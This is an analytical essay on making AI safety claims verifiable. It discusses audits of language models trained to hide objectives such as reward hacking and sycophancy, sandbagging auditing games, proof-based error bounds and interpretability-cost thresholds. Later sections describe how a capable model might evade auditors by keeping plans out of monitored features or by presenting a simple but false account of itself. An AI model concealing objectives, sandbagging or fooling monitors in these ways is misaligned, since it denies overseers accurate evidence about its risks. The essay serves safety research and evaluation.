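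In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. She adds that companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. A claim that states the hours or compute needed to reach a result could be one, because an outsider could use the same amount and see whether they get the same result.

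### Searching for a dangerous objective

A developer could claim that a team with a certain kind of access and a certain number of hours would probably find a dangerous objective if the model had one. A failed search means little unless we know how long it took, since an afternoon of chatting with a model and six months of studying its weights can both end with nothing found.

To support this kind of search claim, researchers can plant an objective in a model and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what the developers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal the objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them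 found it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, a rate of 75 percent, but with so few teams the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also studied the same model, so we can't tell from this result how much the rate varies between objectives. The rate is also per team, whereas for a search claim we need to specify how the chance of success depends on hours and access.

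Suppose the 75 percent is right anyway, and that 5 percent of models like the one under review have a dangerous objective. Of 10,000 such models, 500 have one. Audits find 375 of these and miss 125. If the auditors never accuse a harmless model, 9,625 models pass, and 125 of them are dangerous:

125 / 9,625 ≈ 1.3%.

A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a dangerous objective from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent, which may still be too high if the possible harm is catastrophic. Getting to 0.1 percent would take a detection rate of about 98 percent. The result also depends heavily on the initial 5 percent estimate, which nobody has measured. If the initial estimate were 50 percent, the same clean audit would lower it only to 20 percent.

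A second audit helps only if it would catch what the first one missed. If the two audits fail independently, the probability falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.3 percent, but it stays at 1.3 percent, regardless of the extra hours spent, if the second team would miss exactly the same objectives.

### Detection rates at a fixed effort

Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a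 milder method, which gave the model evasive answers to imitate, or a stronger one, which also penalised confessions.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The last column below applies the earlier calculation to their success rates, again assuming a 5 percent prior and no false accusations.

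| Tools | Models | Success rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | All | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Chat plus the best tool | All | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| Chat plus the best tool | Trained on documents, milder concealment training | 86.6% | 0.7% |
| Average over tools | Trained on conversations, stronger concealment training | 22.2% | 3.9% |

The best tool used only the target's written output. A second model wrote a varied set of text openings, the target continued them outside its usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Tools that used the target's activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models with milder concealment training. On the models with stronger concealment training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. So an auditor can make a search claim without any mechanistic explanation, and at present might do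 better without one.

Interpretability reduced the effort needed in some cases. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. If those are the true rates and the runs are independent, reaching a 75 percent chance of success would take 22 runs with chat alone and 2 with the autoencoder. These numbers are rough, and two tools that don't read activations did better, at 15 of 16. But a useful cost figure would take this form, giving the effort needed to reach a given detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the effort per run, so they measured each tool's detection rate at only one level of effort. Their results don't show how much a longer investigation would find, or whether some behaviours would stay hidden however long it lasted.

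Their results do support using a different method for a second audit. In 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, the agent found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found this habit in 41. Chat alone did better at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare, with 60 successes compared with 37 with Petri.

More runs also produce more wrong guesses. The 22 runs with chat alone would yield 220 guesses, and a real auditor wouldn't know which one was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set stricter rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where auditors looked for sandbagging models, which deliberately do worse on a test than they could. To win outright, a team of three or four auditors had to assign at least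 90 percent credence to every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to every honest one. A referee also had to find their evidence legible. These rules are closer to what a safety case needs, since a regulator must be able to follow the evidence. Black-box access, which lets auditors see only inputs and outputs, wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Why planted objectives may be a poor guide

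Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to audit. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which tends to change a small and readable part of the model's representations. An objective that emerged gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. The investigating agent also knew that a behaviour had been planted, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop looking for something that may not exist.

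The gap between 86.6 and 22.2 percent is a more direct reason for caution. Part of it comes from the choice of tool, but the average over all tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest. The behaviours were the same in every group, so how the researchers planted and concealed them made a large difference. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a future model with a dangerous objective of its own.

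The rates could also be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, 25,000 tokens is a short investigation, and some natural objectives might show up in ordinary use more often than the planted ones did. But a developer who quotes a rate from planted objectives in a safety case can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out. They need a separate argument that natural objectives would be about as easy to find, and there is no good evidence for that yet.

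### Proving a limit on errors

Another option is to make a bound claim, which is a claim that a certain amount of computation is enough to prove a limit on how often the model fails. This avoids the problem with planted objectives, because a valid proof holds regardless of how the model got its weights. An outsider can also rerun the check without trusting the people who found the explanation.

The trouble is how loose the limits are. The cubic proof for the small networks that pick the largest of four numbers allows 47,000 errors per million inputs, when the networks actually made about 800. Neither figure would be acceptable for catastrophic errors. Ordinary testing sets a demanding standard here: 3 million random trials without a failure are enough to say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. A proof is worth its extra cost only where testing can't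 help, for instance because a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. (Estimating rare failures without sampling, as ARC hopes to do, would require less computation, but its estimates can be wrong.)

A proof also needs a formal definition of failure. It's easy to define the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a piece of advice helps someone hide a crime. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* describes mathematically guaranteeing a system's safety in the real world as probably infeasible. For now, a bound claim could support at most a narrow part of a safety case, about a component small enough to prove things about and with a precisely defined task.

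### Requiring understanding to be affordable

A regulator could instead forbid the release of any model whose cost of understanding exceeds a set limit. In the 2020 exchange with Filan, Shah suggested a similar law, which would ban building any system with more than a certain amount of compute unless it was mechanistically transparent. Shah thought interpretability research would make such a law cheaper to comply with, and so easier to pass.

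Filan doubted this. He replied that if transparency barely works or is extremely expensive, the law looks worse than other laws that would stop people building powerful AI. Small improvements in interpretability would then achieve almost nothing, unless they lowered the cost enough to make this law the best option.

Suppose, for example, that the law applies to any model that costs more than $100 million to train. If understanding a model costs 100 times as much as training it, a developer who goes just over the limit has to spend another $10 billion, so anyone with less than $10.1 billion will stop at the limit. The law then works as a cap on compute, and a plain cap would be simpler to enforce. Cutting the ratio from 50,000 to 5,000 lowers the cost of understanding the model from $5 trillion to $500 billion, which would hardly change anyone's decision. At a ratio of one, training and understanding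 the model cost $200 million together, which many developers might pay.

The law would also have to say what developers must understand. Guide Labs can show which named concepts raised a token's score at a tiny fraction of the cost of training, but this leaves most of the model unexplained. If developers may choose the question, they will choose a cheap one. And a low cost isn't evidence of safety, because a dangerous model may be easy to understand and a harmless one very hard. Somebody has to do the work and act on what it reveals. (Partial understanding might be enough if the law named the right part.)

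It also matters who understands the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent but that no person understands. Under time pressure, the person who approves a release may sign such a document without knowing whether it is right. They propose that the approver should write a short safety case about their own understanding. It would include evidence that the approver can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise the argument, and a list of what they don't grasp and whether that matters.

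Barrett and colleagues tried this on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They devised tests for the decision-maker but haven't yet given them to anyone. Their proposal shows that a threshold based on the developer's spending would miss the time the decision-maker needs to understand the model. A laboratory might pay for an excellent explanation that an executive or regulator still needs weeks to absorb. They also observe that it may be useful to know that people can't understand a very advanced system. On that view, a high cost is a reason to wait, even if it doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

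### Models that resist explanation

The most serious objection to all of this is that a capable model could make itself costlier to understand. Researchers measure detection rates and costs on models that aren't working against them, or that have learned only to avoid confessing. A model that knew how auditors work might keep its plans out of the features they watch. The measured cost would then be right for every model except the one that mattered. (Obfuscation is the extreme case.)

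Grosse's sketch addresses this by assuming that a model with no training signal to help it couldn't work out how to manipulate its own activations, because this would take capabilities "well beyond what we consider plausible". The sketch adds that a real safety case would need to justify this assumption, and that it isn't clear how. A commenter on *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* suggested testing this by asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then repeating the request with models of different sizes. If larger models were better at suppressing the feature, rates measured on small models would be too optimistic for large ones.

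One precaution in all three sketches is never to train on the features that the safety case relies on, which removes the most obvious way for a model to learn to evade them. This is harder to follow than it sounds, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop may be selecting for a model that doesn't set them off.

Another reply is to measure the effort an audit takes when an opponent is trying to defeat it. In the sandbagging games, a red team of three or four people chose the tests and built the models to defeat the auditors. A detection rate from such a contest is more convincing than one from models that nobody designed to evade detection. But it shows how well auditors do against a few people with limited time, and a future model may be better at hiding than the red team was.

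How much damage a resistant model does also depends on the kind of claim. A search claim can fail without anyone noticing, because an auditor who misses a hidden objective reports a clean result. A model can't make a valid proof false. It can at most make a tight bound take more work to prove, and the developer would see that the bound was loose. Similarly, a threshold gives some protection because a model that takes too much work to understand doesn't get released, provided the developer and regulator follow the rule.

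A model pursuing a hidden objective would have a reason to appear easy to explain, with a simple but false account of its behaviour for auditors to find. It could then easily pass a cost threshold. A proof based on the false account would give a poor bound, which would alert the auditors, but so far researchers can write useful proofs only for very small networks.
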